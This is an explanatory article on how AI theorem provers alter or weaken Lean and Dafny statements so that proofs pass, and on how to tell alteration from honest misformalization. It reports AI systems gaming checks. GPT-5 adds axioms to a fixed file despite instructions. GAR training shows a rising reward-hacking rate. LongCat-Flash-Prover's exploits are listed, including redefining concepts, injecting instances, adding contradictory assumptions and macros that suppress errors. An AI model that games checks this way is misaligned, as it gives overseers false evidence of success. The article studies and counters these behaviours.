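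A formal version can also distort the original problem. A 1962 Olympiad problem asks for all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. The Easy Mode version in the miniF2F benchmark requires a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that every number in the range is a solution. Another miniF2F problem asks for a + b + c, where a, b and c come from solving an equation, and includes c = 2 as a hypothesis.

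To measure the effect on scores, Liu and colleagues had Lean experts rewrite two benchmarks in Hard Mode and used two others that already had Hard Mode versions. They tested Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover, in three set-ups with 32 attempts per problem. In the first, it received the Easy Mode statements. In the second, it received the Hard Mode statements and had to fill both gaps itself. In the third, a general-purpose model, GPT-OSS-120B, first solved the problem in ordinary language, checked its own work and wrote its answer into the statement, and the prover then proved the result.

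| Benchmark | Problems | Easy Mode | Hard Mode, prover alone | Hard Mode, answer found first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 23 | 36 |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 57 | 201 |
| FIMO (Olympiad shortlist problems) | 149 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The totals include problems that never asked for an answer, and these problems are the same in both modes. The largest drop is on miniF2F, where the prover alone went from 215 solved problems to 57. Most of that drop can't be due to the difficulty of finding the answers, because GPT-OSS-120B found all of them, though the model may have seen these public problems in training. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the prover's lack of training on statements with two gaps. Answers were much easier to find than proofs on PutnamBench, where the general-purpose model got 86% of the 340 answers right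 but the combined system proved only 19 of those problems.

Liu and colleagues checked the proofs from the prover alone by hand and removed those in which the model had copied the question into the answer. Lean accepted these proofs, so counting them would have raised the prover's scores. They report seeing this copying frequently but do not give a number. In their two-model system, the prover never sees the hole where the answer goes, so it cannot fill it with the question.

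The best systems on PutnamBench no longer score lower in Hard Mode, where they aren't given the answers. Ganguly and colleagues report that by October 2026 the top score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was 100% both with and without the answers.

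## Telling alteration from honest misformalization

ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, includes an exercise about inner product spaces, which can be real or complex. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) points out that the Lean version released with the benchmark covers only complex spaces. This was a translation error, which expert reviewers later corrected. But a model that had trouble with the real case could have produced exactly the same text by leaving that case out, so the statement alone does not show which happened.

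### A difference in cause

A change to a theorem statement is an honest error if the model would have made it even if the change had not helped with the proof. Otherwise, it is an alteration. Telling the two apart requires working out what caused the change, but doesn't require a view about what the model intended.

A simple search can exploit a flaw in a checker, and explaining this doesn't require assuming intent. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a prover that proved 2 = 3 in an early version of a simplified environment for equations. The environment used approximate arithmetic to check expressions without variables. The prover turned 2 = 3 into an equation between e^(−e^(e²)) and e^(−e^(e³)), two numbers so small that the computer rounded both to 0. The search kept whatever steps the checker accepted. The same kind of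 explanation can apply when the fault is in the statement rather than the checker.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) also avoid the question of intent. They define "formalization gaming" as unfaithful translation whose errors let a proof compile when it would not have compiled with a faithful translation. This is close to statement alteration, but it depends only on the outcome, so an honest slip that makes an impossible proof possible would count as gaming.

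### What counts as evidence

Alteration is easiest to tell from honest misformalization when the model was given a formal statement. The model then had nothing to translate, so any difference between that statement and the one it proved arose while it was writing the proof. But comparing the two statements doesn't show why they differ. The model may have miscopied a symbol, or it may have repaired a false statement.

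If the model wrote the statement itself, the direction of its errors can help distinguish alteration from honest error. Honest errors should sometimes make the goal harder or even false, while alterations should make it easier. Any count of errors has to include statements the model failed to prove. Suppose a model mistranslates 20 problems out of 100 without bias, making ten statements false and ten too weak. It can't prove the false ones, so every error among its accepted proofs will be a weakening, and the model will look as if it cheated.

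Timing also helps distinguish the two. A misreading is usually present in the first draft, whereas a change made to make a proof succeed should appear after failed attempts. Timing can mislead, though, because people often discover that a statement is wrong when they fail to prove it. Adding a missing condition at that point corrects an honest error, so it matters whether the original statement was provable.

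A more direct test is to prevent changes to the statement once the proving starts and see which errors disappear. The model probably made those errors because it had trouble with the proof. The remaining errors are not necessarily honest mistakes, because a model that expects to prove the statement later may choose an easy reading when first writing it down.

Finally, the model may disclose the change. Disclosure is weak evidence of the cause, since a model may openly add a hypothesis because it was stuck, and a model that makes an honest error hasn't noticed anything to disclose. But disclosure does determine whether the reader is misled or knows that the weaker theorem is a partial result.

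Most of this evidence comes from comparing many attempts, so it is rarely clear whether a single case is alteration or honest misformalization. The exceptions are cases with a record of how the statement changed, such as a file's version history or the model's written reasoning.

### Honest errors in both directions

Lample and colleagues also report a clear case of honest error. A problem from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad takes whole numbers a > b > c > d > 0 that satisfy

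ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c)

and asks for a proof that ab + cd is not prime. The version in the miniF2F benchmark used Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so that 3 − 5 = 0. The prover found a valid proof, but Lample and colleagues note that this quirk made the exercise too easy and that the proof fails on the corrected statement.

The quirk makes the hypotheses contradictory. The numbers 21, 18, 14 and 1 satisfy the original equation, with both sides equal to 312. In Lean, 18 + 1 − 21 is 0 instead of −2, so the right side becomes 26 × 14 = 364 and the equation fails. It fails for all other numbers too. If a is greater than b + d, Lean's right side exceeds the left by the positive amount (b − c)(c − d). If a is at most b + d, the subtraction works normally, but the right side is still larger. The theorem therefore holds trivially, and the model proves it by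 showing that the left side is always smaller.

The benchmark supplied this statement and the prover only proposed tactics for it, so the prover cannot have altered it. If the prover had written the statement itself, the case would look very suspicious.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows how common such errors are through an audit of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The table lists some of the errors found and the effect of each on the theorem.

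| Problem | Error in the Lean version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 Olympiad inequality (miniF2F) | Omits the question of when equality occurs | Easier |
| Periodic words (CombiBench, since corrected) | Says that no number below N is a period, but 0 always is | Trivial, because the hypotheses contradict each other |
| A sum over the divisors of n (FormalMath) | Includes n = 0, where the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1 | Trivial |
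| Midpoints of 997 points (CombiBench, since corrected) | Lets the points coincide | False |
| Comparison of two sets of numbers (FormalMath) | Uses subtraction that stops at 0 | False |
| Linear algebra exercise (ProofNet) | Omits the condition that a space has finite dimension | Still true, and more general |

The comparison of two sets has the same flaw as the 2001 Olympiad problem, with the opposite result. The task is to show that the set of numbers a² + 1 is a proper subset of the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5. The second set therefore lacks 2, which is in the first set, so the statement is false.

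A theorem with fewer hypotheses claims more, so omitting a hypothesis makes a statement stronger and harder to prove, not weaker and easier as Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe. The problem about midpoints therefore became false when the Lean version left out the condition that the points are distinct. The linear algebra exercise remains true because the fact it relies on about subspaces also holds in infinite dimensions.

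To search at scale, they wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as a division without a condition ruling out a zero denominator. Each program first tries to prove the missing condition and issues a warning only if it can't. The programs issued 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 entries in total. The largest groups were 1,518 warnings about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Many warnings are false alarms, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total does not give an error rate.

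A machine-checked certificate confirms the fault in 398 of the findings. Of these, 199 are unsound axioms in ProverBench, which a solver could cite instead of proving anything. Another 79 are theorems with a concrete counterexample. The programs cannot check whether a sound statement means the same as the original problem, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested language models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

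*Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet statements, gives a better idea of whether honest errors make a goal easier or harder to prove. It found 104 statements that were false and another 100 that were not false but still did not match the original exercise, so about half of the unfaithful statements were impossible to prove. If a model's own translations contained many errors and almost none of them made the goal harder, they would differ markedly from this pattern.

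Errors in formal statements can make benchmark scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems. Two provers had solved none of the originals; one then solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On ProofNet, provers scored lower after reviewers repaired its weakened statements. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that the statements are good.

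The audit also covers faults in the software that runs the tests, which can only raise scores. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?` could combine with another error so that Lean dropped the theorem without checking it and reported no problem. At least three solutions claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean also treats a statement as available when a benchmark states it with `sorry`, so a prover can cite the unproved statement in a "proof" of the same claim. These faults allow defective proofs to pass without changing the meaning of the statement, so comparing statements would not reveal them.

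### A test for formalization gaming

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit their control over the statement, using 303 logic problems (203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval). Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. It writes the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. No library of definitions constrains the translation, and adding an axiom has the same effect as adding a hypothesis.

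In the main set-up the model wrote the statement and the proof together, with three variants of the instructions:

- In the baseline, the model chose its own answer.
- In the directed variant, the instructions named an answer, and the model had to prove it or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once for true and once for false.
- The nudged variant added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of a model reporting failure.

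In a separate, two-stage set-up, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem with `sorry` as the proof. It then received that file and the English text, with instructions to supply the proof and not to modify the axioms or the theorem. Every condition was run three times. The model had up to three attempts per stage and could revise its code after seeing Lean's error messages.

The researchers looked for wrong definite answers, problems the model had "proved" both true and false, and changes between the two stages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the flagged translations were faithful.

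When the models wrote everything together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In the baseline, both models reported uncertainty in 27–43% of cases, and 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure 40–76% of the time. The judge examined 124 wrong answers and found that the translation was faithful in 95 of them. The nudge may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers given under it involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two variants. After FOLIO problems with faulty premises or labels were removed, neither model had proofs in both directions for more than four problems from that collection. On Multi-LogiEval the number was up to 11, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

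In the two-stage setup, by contrast, GPT-5 added axioms to the fixed file in 107 of 909 runs, while DeepSeek-R1 did so once. Two of GPT-5's cases came from faulty problems. In 59 of the other 105, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In others, GPT-5 added common knowledge missing from the premises (17 cases), an invented fact (13) or a contradiction (12).

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proofs. On 73 problems, it added an axiom in some runs but not in others. The runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 attempts, and the others averaged 1.31. The comparison is between runs on the same problems, so differences in difficulty between problems don't explain the gap.

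The two models handled one problem differently. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5's translation of the premises did not connect Tokyo with the last summer Olympics, so it could not finish the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so it did not present the proof as a success. DeepSeek-R1 had already translated the premise in the first stage as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It noted in its written reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", which was correct, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

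#### What the results support

The null result supports only the narrow claim that these two models rarely forced a proof on short logic problems when they had an accepted way to give up. Most of the problems put little pressure on them, and in the baseline, GPT-5's code for FOLIO usually compiled on the first attempt. A prover working on a hard theorem fails far more often, and a model in training may get no reward for admitting failure.

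The methods could also miss gaming. Two of the three signals require a wrong answer or a pair of contradictory proofs, and DeepSeek-R1's translation of the medals problem produced neither. Kim and colleagues also sampled correct answers, but they used the same judge to assess them. When they checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed.

The evidence about GPT-5's added axioms is much stronger. The model had a fixed statement and was told not to change it. Most of the changes made the goal easier to prove, often by assuming it outright, and they were associated with failed attempts. This is good evidence of statement alteration, though the final answer sometimes disclosed the problem.

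The second stage had to return a complete proof and could not go back to correct the first. If the conclusion did not follow from the premises, no honest proof existed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have encouraged unfaithful output. We therefore cannot conclude that separating the stages caused the alterations. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", GPT-5 gave 13 wrong definite answers in the baseline and 90 in the two-stage set-up. DeepSeek-R1's wrong definite answers rose from 12 to 55, although it hardly ever changed the fixed file.

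The second stage could also change any part of the file, because it returned the whole file and only an instruction prohibited changes. A simple comparison of the two files found every added axiom, and software that rejected any difference would have blocked them. Such a check could not have caught a premise that was wrong from the start, as in DeepSeek-R1's case.

### Statements that drift during long projects

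In a project that lasts days or weeks, the version history can show when a statement changed. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a result about plasmas. During the work, the main theorem accumulated 42 hypotheses, most of which should have been proved as lemmas. Assuming a fact removes the need to prove it, so the number of `sorry` placeholders stayed low and the project seemed to be going well. After the person in charge complained repeatedly, the theorem ended up with 12 hypotheses. Part of that reduction came from bundling 15 conditions into one, but the proof also derived some facts it had previously assumed.

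*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) describes a similar problem with a theorem about the best accuracy that any estimation method can achieve. The agents produced a complete proof, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but of a weaker theorem. It relied on assumptions that the source did not make, including one that excluded a loss function the original theorem allows. An audit then checked whether each assumption was justified by the source or by the way Lean represents the mathematics. Four were not, and the agents started again with a proof closer to the source.

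In both projects the extra assumptions came from the proof work. A misreading of the source would not explain why they kept accumulating, or why they were just what a shortcut needed. This is reasonable evidence of alteration, even though the theorem stated the assumptions openly.

An honest error can also lead to alterations. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that an agent translating a textbook overlooked a condition at the end of a long definition. Early checks missed the omission. A later proof kept failing, and the agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. The paper describes a general pattern in which agents that inherit a faulty statement work around it instead of correcting it. The first error is honest, but agents add the workarounds to help later proofs go through.

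Tracing an error to the translation therefore doesn't show why it was made. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system for long formalization projects, recorded 32 defective areas in a run on two problems associated with Erdős. It attributed 26 to departures from a sound source proof and six to gaps in the source. The 26 could include both careless translations and changes made to ease a proof. In one of the 26, a condition meant to restrict a mathematical object was so loose that a trivial object satisfied it.

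Some systems try to prevent drift by fixing the main theorem before proving begins. *Turing Agent* (2026) gives the statement and the proof to separate agents, and the prover cannot change the main theorem or its supporting definitions. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes Trellis, which also starts from approved statements. In its designers' early experiments, a single unfaithful definition often undermined every theorem they wanted. The initial review still matters because fixing the statements preserves any honest error the reviewers missed.

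*FormalFlow*, a system used to formalize a theorem from quantum complexity theory, lets its agents use conditional lemmas along the way. Repeated audits then restore the intended statement of any theorem from the paper being formalized, even if its proof needs a `sorry` again. The missing work becomes a task for a later session (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, 2026), so weakening a theorem does not count as finishing it.

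### Lean code for part of a paper

The roughly 38 OpenAI papers whose Lean code does not state the main theorem are harder to classify. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has the impression OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalizations were finished.

On the public evidence, these are partial formalizations. There is no public record that a model received the main theorem in Lean and returned something else, and OpenAI never said that the code proved that theorem. The code does prove less than the paper claims, and if Buzzard is right about the unfinished work, the reason is difficulty with the main theorem. Both are signs of alteration, but work that stops halfway shows them too. Calling these alterations would require a record of what the model was asked to prove.

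Readers could still easily be misled into thinking that the results with Lean code are safe. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, OpenAI wrote in its notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that some of the results without Lean code could have issues. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate of correctness, but immediately added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A line beside each file naming the theorem it proves would have prevented the confusion.

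### Special cases in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also contains many results that are narrower than their counterparts in the literature. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected parts of the proof with the published mathematics. One AI agent compared each published passage with the Lean code, and a second agent checked the first one's report. Some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves, the curves that a counterexample to the theorem would produce.

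Others use different definitions. In the literature, an elliptic curve is sometimes defined as "modular" if a certain geometric map onto it exists. The Lean definition instead requires a sequence of numbers from the curve to match one from a modular form. Mathematicians know how the two definitions are related, but the audit found no Lean proof connecting them. None of the differences Asher investigated established an error in the Lean proof or the literature.

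The narrower lemmas would look like alterations if judged only by whether the change made them easier to prove, because special cases usually are easier. The model's reasoning also shows it looking for special cases when the general ones were hard. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the fourth day the model realized one lemma needed a deep theorem that the project had expected to take months. It then found a shortcut for the Frey curve that did not work for the lemma as stated.

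The task was to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and a person wrote its one-line formal statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a comparison program confirmed that the final statement matches Mathlib's. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. The narrower lemmas were therefore enough to prove the full theorem, and choosing them was a normal way to avoid proving more than the theorem required.

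Anthropic also discloses that the proof covers deep theorems such as Ribet's only in the special cases it needs, which matters to anyone who wants to use those theorems elsewhere. If someone had asked for a formal proof of Ribet's theorem in general, presenting the same Lean code as complete would have substituted a weaker statement for the one requested.

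## What happens when training rewards any accepted proof

If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, training reinforces a proof of an altered theorem as strongly as a proof of the original. The damage depends on the share of accepted proofs that prove altered theorems, which is highest for the hardest theorems.

### Why hard theorems favour alteration

Suppose a prover alters the statement in 3% of its attempts, and half of those pass. The table shows the results of 1,000 attempts at an easy theorem and 1,000 at a hard one.

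| | Easy theorem | Hard theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest attempt passes | 40% | 0.5% |
| Accepted honest proofs | 388 | about 5 |
| Accepted altered proofs | 15 | 15 |
| Altered share of accepted proofs | 3.7% | about 75% |

The prover alters both theorems equally often, but it so rarely proves the hard one as stated that proofs of altered versions outnumber proofs of the original three to one. Training then raises the probability of every accepted proof. In the next round, the prover alters the hard theorem more often, and altered versions make up a larger share of its accepted proofs.

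Many training programs make this worse by dropping a theorem from the batch when every attempt at it fails, since the model can't learn from identical rewards. If one attempt passes by altering the statement, the theorem stays in the batch, and training rewards only the alteration.

Training can still work when the checker makes some errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as natural selection among types of answer, and finds that wrong answers die out as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a finding that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss, because they average out. But it adds that an error that always favours the same wrong program never averages out, so training keeps rewarding that program. Altering a theorem exploits this kind of error, because Lean accepts a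 valid proof of the altered theorem every time.

### Whether training amplifies the habit

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about training that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, such training multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a problem by the same factor, so the ratio of altered to honest proofs among them stays the same.

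Training can make a prover alter theorems much more often even if it never favours altered proofs over honest ones. On the hard theorem above, only 2% of attempts pass at the start, and about three-quarters of those passing attempts alter the theorem. If training continues until nearly every attempt passes, the prover goes from altering the theorem in 3% of attempts to altering it in about 75%.

Real training departs from the ideal because the same parameters handle every problem, so a reward on one problem changes behaviour on others. Li and colleagues measured this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the scoring program accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because it penalized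 that answer on every other problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average. A control model with separate parameters for each problem showed almost no such trend.

The evidence for the fall to 2.5% is much stronger than the evidence for the rise to 16.0%. The ten runs that produced the 16.0% figure ended between 2% and 56%, and their median of 11% is slightly below the starting share. At three times the learning rate, though, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

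Altering a theorem statement resembles giving the wrong answer that is accepted on every problem. If the scoring program never compares the proved statement with the original, adding a convenient hypothesis works on almost any theorem and is never penalized. This is a reason to expect training to amplify the habit in provers, but the experiment did not involve proofs.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that the effect of rewarding a faulty behaviour depends mainly on how often the model already shows it and how well it agrees with the real goal. Some provers alter statements fairly often before any further training, so they don't have to discover the behaviour during that training.

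*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the feedback loop mathematically. Other things being equal, the larger the share of errors among accepted answers, the more strongly the reward encourages further errors. The paper also proves that no method can detect these errors from the training record alone, because the attempts and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker therefore doesn't help, and detecting the errors requires information from another source. If the prover was given a formal statement, a program can easily provide that information by comparing the statement with the submitted one.

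### The GAR experiment

*GAR*, the training method from October 2025 that tracks how often provers change statements, shows that they do so more often as training progresses. It trains two models, a composer and a prover, against each other. The composer takes two problems in ordinary language from a pool of about 793,000 and combines them into a harder one. Another model translates the result into Lean, and a compile check removes malformed statements. The prover then receives both versions of the problem and writes 16 proofs. Each training step uses 1,024 new problems.

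The composer earns a reward for problems that are difficult but solvable:

composer reward = (1 − p) × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the 16 proofs that pass, and m is the share in which the prover modified the statement. The composer's reward is 0 if no proof passes. If a quarter of the proofs pass, the composer gets 0.75 when the prover never modifies the statement and 0.375 when it does so in half of its proofs. The prover's reward is 1 for a proof that keeps the statement and 0.5 for one that modifies it.

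To see what these penalties do, the researchers trained a version of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with both of them removed. The modification rate rose at every recorded step:

| Step | Modification rate without the penalties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.94% |
| 1 | 48.18% |
| 2 | 60.42% |
| 3 | 71.82% |
| 4 | 74.11% |

With the penalties, the rate stayed below 40%. The paper says the prover simplified statements without the penalties, and it calls the rise a clear signal of reward hacking.

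The rate is the share of theorems that the prover modified in at least one of its 16 attempts, so it is much higher than the share of attempts. If each attempt independently had the same chance q of a modification, the two would be related by

rate = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

A rate of 42.94% then corresponds to about 3.4% of attempts, and 74.11% to about 8.1%. These are probably underestimates, because a prover is likely to modify some theorems repeatedly and leave others alone. At the extreme, if it modified the same 74% of theorems in every attempt, the share of attempts would also be 74%. The rate also counts modifications whether or not Lean accepted the proof.

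The comparison has other limits. The run without penalties changed the rewards of both models at once, so it doesn't show which penalty mattered more. Each run also generated its own problems, and a composer that isn't penalized when the prover modifies statements may start to produce more problems that the prover is likely to modify, such as very hard or false ones. There was already a small gap between the runs at step 0. The rise from 43% to 74% still doesn't look accidental, but part of it may come from the problems rather than the prover.

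Despite the penalties, the number of problems with a modified statement rose after full GAR training. On the same 244 miniF2F problems, with 32 attempts each, it nearly doubled for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 17 to 32. For Goedel-Prover-V2 it rose from 59 to 66, an increase small enough to be chance.

### What half a reward does

The published formula for the prover's reward has no term for whether Lean accepted the proof. But the paper describes the reward as being for correct proofs, so failed proofs presumably earn 0.

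In that case, altering a statement still earns more reward on average whenever it more than doubles the chance of acceptance. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability h and an altered one with probability a. The expected rewards are h and a/2, so altering earns more if a is greater than 2h. If h is 40%, an altered attempt would have to pass more than 80% of the time. If h is 1%, it would have to pass only more than 2% of the time, which almost any useful extra hypothesis would achieve.

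The choice of training problems makes this more likely. GAR trains the prover only on statements where at least one proof passes and no more than half do. Altering a statement could not double the chance of success on a theorem that honest attempts already prove more than half the time. GAR excludes most such theorems as too easy, which leaves mostly theorems where altering the statement could have that effect.

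The penalty is even weaker than the factor of 0.5 suggests, because training adjusts each reward for the average and standard deviation of its group. When the only accepted proof in a group is an altered one, the penalty has no effect. For example, if one proof in a group of 16 passes and the other 15 earn 0, the advantage of the accepted proof is √15, or about 3.87, whether its reward is 1 or 0.5. Halving the only nonzero reward also halves the average and the standard deviation, so the advantage stays the same.

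The penalty does have an effect when the group also contains an honest proof. If one honest and one altered proof pass, their advantages are about 3.44 and 1.54, so training favours the honest one but still makes the altered one more likely. An altered proof gets a negative advantage only if the average reward in its group is above 0.5. That can't happen if the group's pass rate is at most half, assuming the pass rate counts every proof Lean accepts.

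A reward of 0 would avoid all of this, because altering the statement would earn no more than failing to prove it. Much of the benefit in GAR may also have come from the composer's penalty, which steers training away from problems where the prover keeps changing the statement.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a much larger Lean prover, with 560 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Meituan. Its scoring program checked that the proof compiled and that the target theorem matched the one given. But the model could edit anything else in the file, including imports, notation and helper definitions.

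Around the 80th training step, the share of attempts that passed suddenly shot up. The developers found this suspicious, investigated, and discovered that the model was exploiting the editable parts of the file. They sorted what they found into nine patterns. One changes the theorem itself, and four or five change its meaning through the surrounding code:

| Pattern | What changes |
|---|---|
| Tampering with the theorem | A trivial theorem replaces the original under the same name |
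| Adding global variables | A declaration earlier in the file adds an assumption, such as a contradiction |
| Redefining background concepts | A name in the statement gets a new meaning |
| Injecting local instances | A symbol such as "divides" gets a new meaning for a type of number |
| Prerequisite tampering | A definition supplied with the problem changes |
| Modifying or adding syntax components | New notation or macros can change how Lean reads the statement, or suppress errors |

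The syntax pattern only partly counts as altering the statement, since a macro can also hide a defective proof and leave the statement unchanged. The other three patterns produce defective proofs: making Lean stop reading the file before the theorem, assuming an unproved axiom, and using keywords that switch off safety checks.

The developers then added a stricter check, which compares the structure of the whole submission with that of the original problem, and resumed training from step 80. They tested two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. One had continued to step 100 with the old reward, and the other had reached step 96 with the new reward.

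| Check | Old reward, step 100 | New reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the proof | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem also matches | 999 | 702 |
| The submission also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

The model trained on the old reward appears to solve 97.6% of the problems under the old checks, but it solves only 27.9% under the stricter check. The model trained on the new reward scores much lower under the old checks, at 68.6%, but has many more valid proofs, at 48.7%. The old reward therefore inflated the score and also produced a model that gave fewer valid proofs than it could have, probably because it cheated on some theorems that it was able to prove.

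Of the 1,003 proofs that Lean accepted from the model trained with the old reward, only four failed the check that the target theorem was unchanged. The old reward had always included this check, so changing the theorem directly earned nothing. Most of the cheating was in parts of the file that the reward did not cover. The stricter check rejected another 713 proofs, but this is not a count of altered statements because it covers several patterns, including defective proofs.

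The new reward did not eliminate the problem within 16 steps. Of the 702 proofs from the new-reward model that passed the old checks, 203 failed the stricter one.

The surge at step 80 alerted the developers, but they would normally welcome a rising pass rate. If the model had learned the same tricks slowly, the curve might have looked like ordinary progress.

### Whether to ban changes

*GAR* gives a reason to discourage changes to the statement without banning them. Provers trained to reason at length have learned to find and correct their own mistakes, and this sometimes leads them to change the statement. According to the paper, a strict ban would suppress self-correction and make the model worse at checking its work. The experiment compares a mild penalty with no penalty, so it doesn't test this claim.

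A prover can do most self-correction without changing the theorem statement. It can rewrite a step, abandon a strategy, or explore a simpler version of the theorem in its reasoning, and still submit a proof of the original. GAR counts any proof with a modified statement as wrong in its benchmark scores, so changing the statement doesn't raise a prover's score.

The case for rewarding a changed statement is stronger when the original is faulty. GAR's problems are machine translations that have passed only a compile check, so some of them are probably false, and repairing a false statement is useful. But the prover gets a reward of 0.5 whether it repairs a false statement or removes the hard part of a true one, so the reward doesn't train it to distinguish the two.

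Other systems give no reward for altered statements, and their models still learn. LongCat-Flash-Prover produced more valid proofs under its stricter reward. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) trains a prover to fill in a missing answer and then prove the result, and checks during training that the submitted statement matches the template. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks altered code below an honest partial proof, and its models also improved. None of these results compares a ban with a mild penalty on the same model, so a ban might have some drawback. But they make it unlikely that a prover must be allowed to change statements in order to improve.

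*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models to write Dafny programs, measures a "hack rate", the share of accepted programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden shortcut. This is more useful than GAR's rate because only accepted attempts earn the full reward, so it is closer to what drives reinforcement. By the same definition, about 71% of the accepted proofs from LongCat's old-reward model were hacks, compared with about 30% for the new-reward model.

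### When the model cannot change the statement

The thesis also shows what a model may do when it gets no reward for altering the specification. The model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 618 programming tasks, each with a Dafny specification. The scoring program compared the `requires` and `ensures` lines with the originals and gave 0 for any change. Otherwise, it gave 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify. The average reward on separate test problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which looked like a success.

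The author then read the model's answers to five of the test problems. In one, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the required area, and the model simply called it. Both programs satisfy the specifications the model was given, so neither is an alteration of the specification. The model had learned to exploit misformalizations and giveaways already in the data. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from these exploits. To fix the problem, the author filtered a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, keeping the 1,149 whose specifications were faithful, were not trivial, and did not give too much away.

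If the model writes the specification itself, there is no original to compare it with. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code and rewarded it when the code verified. The model wrote weak specifications that the code satisfied trivially. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that models have an incentive to do this because an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. Its scoring program therefore gives 0 for trivial lines such as `ensures true` and for any change to the code.

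## Rewritten specifications in verified code

If a model weakens a program's specification, the proof gets easier and the code can get simpler, because the program no longer has to do everything the original specification required.

### An array search

Ma and colleagues illustrate their work with a Dafny method that searches an array for a number:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
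  // First: i lies between 0 and the length of the array.
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length
  // Second: if i is a position in the array, the entry there is x.
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x
  // Third: no entry before position i is x.
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x
```

Lines starting with `//` are comments that explain the postconditions below them. `a[i]` is the entry at position `i`, counting from 0, and `==>` means "implies".

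Together, the postconditions allow only one answer for each input. If `x` is in the array, `i` must be the position of its first occurrence. Otherwise `i` must equal the length of the array, which means "not found". The program therefore has to search, usually with a loop that stops at the first match. The loop needs the invariant that no entry checked so far equals `x`.

Any of these edits makes the search unnecessary:

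| Edit to the specification | Body that then verifies |
|---|---|
| Delete the third postcondition | `i := a.Length;` |
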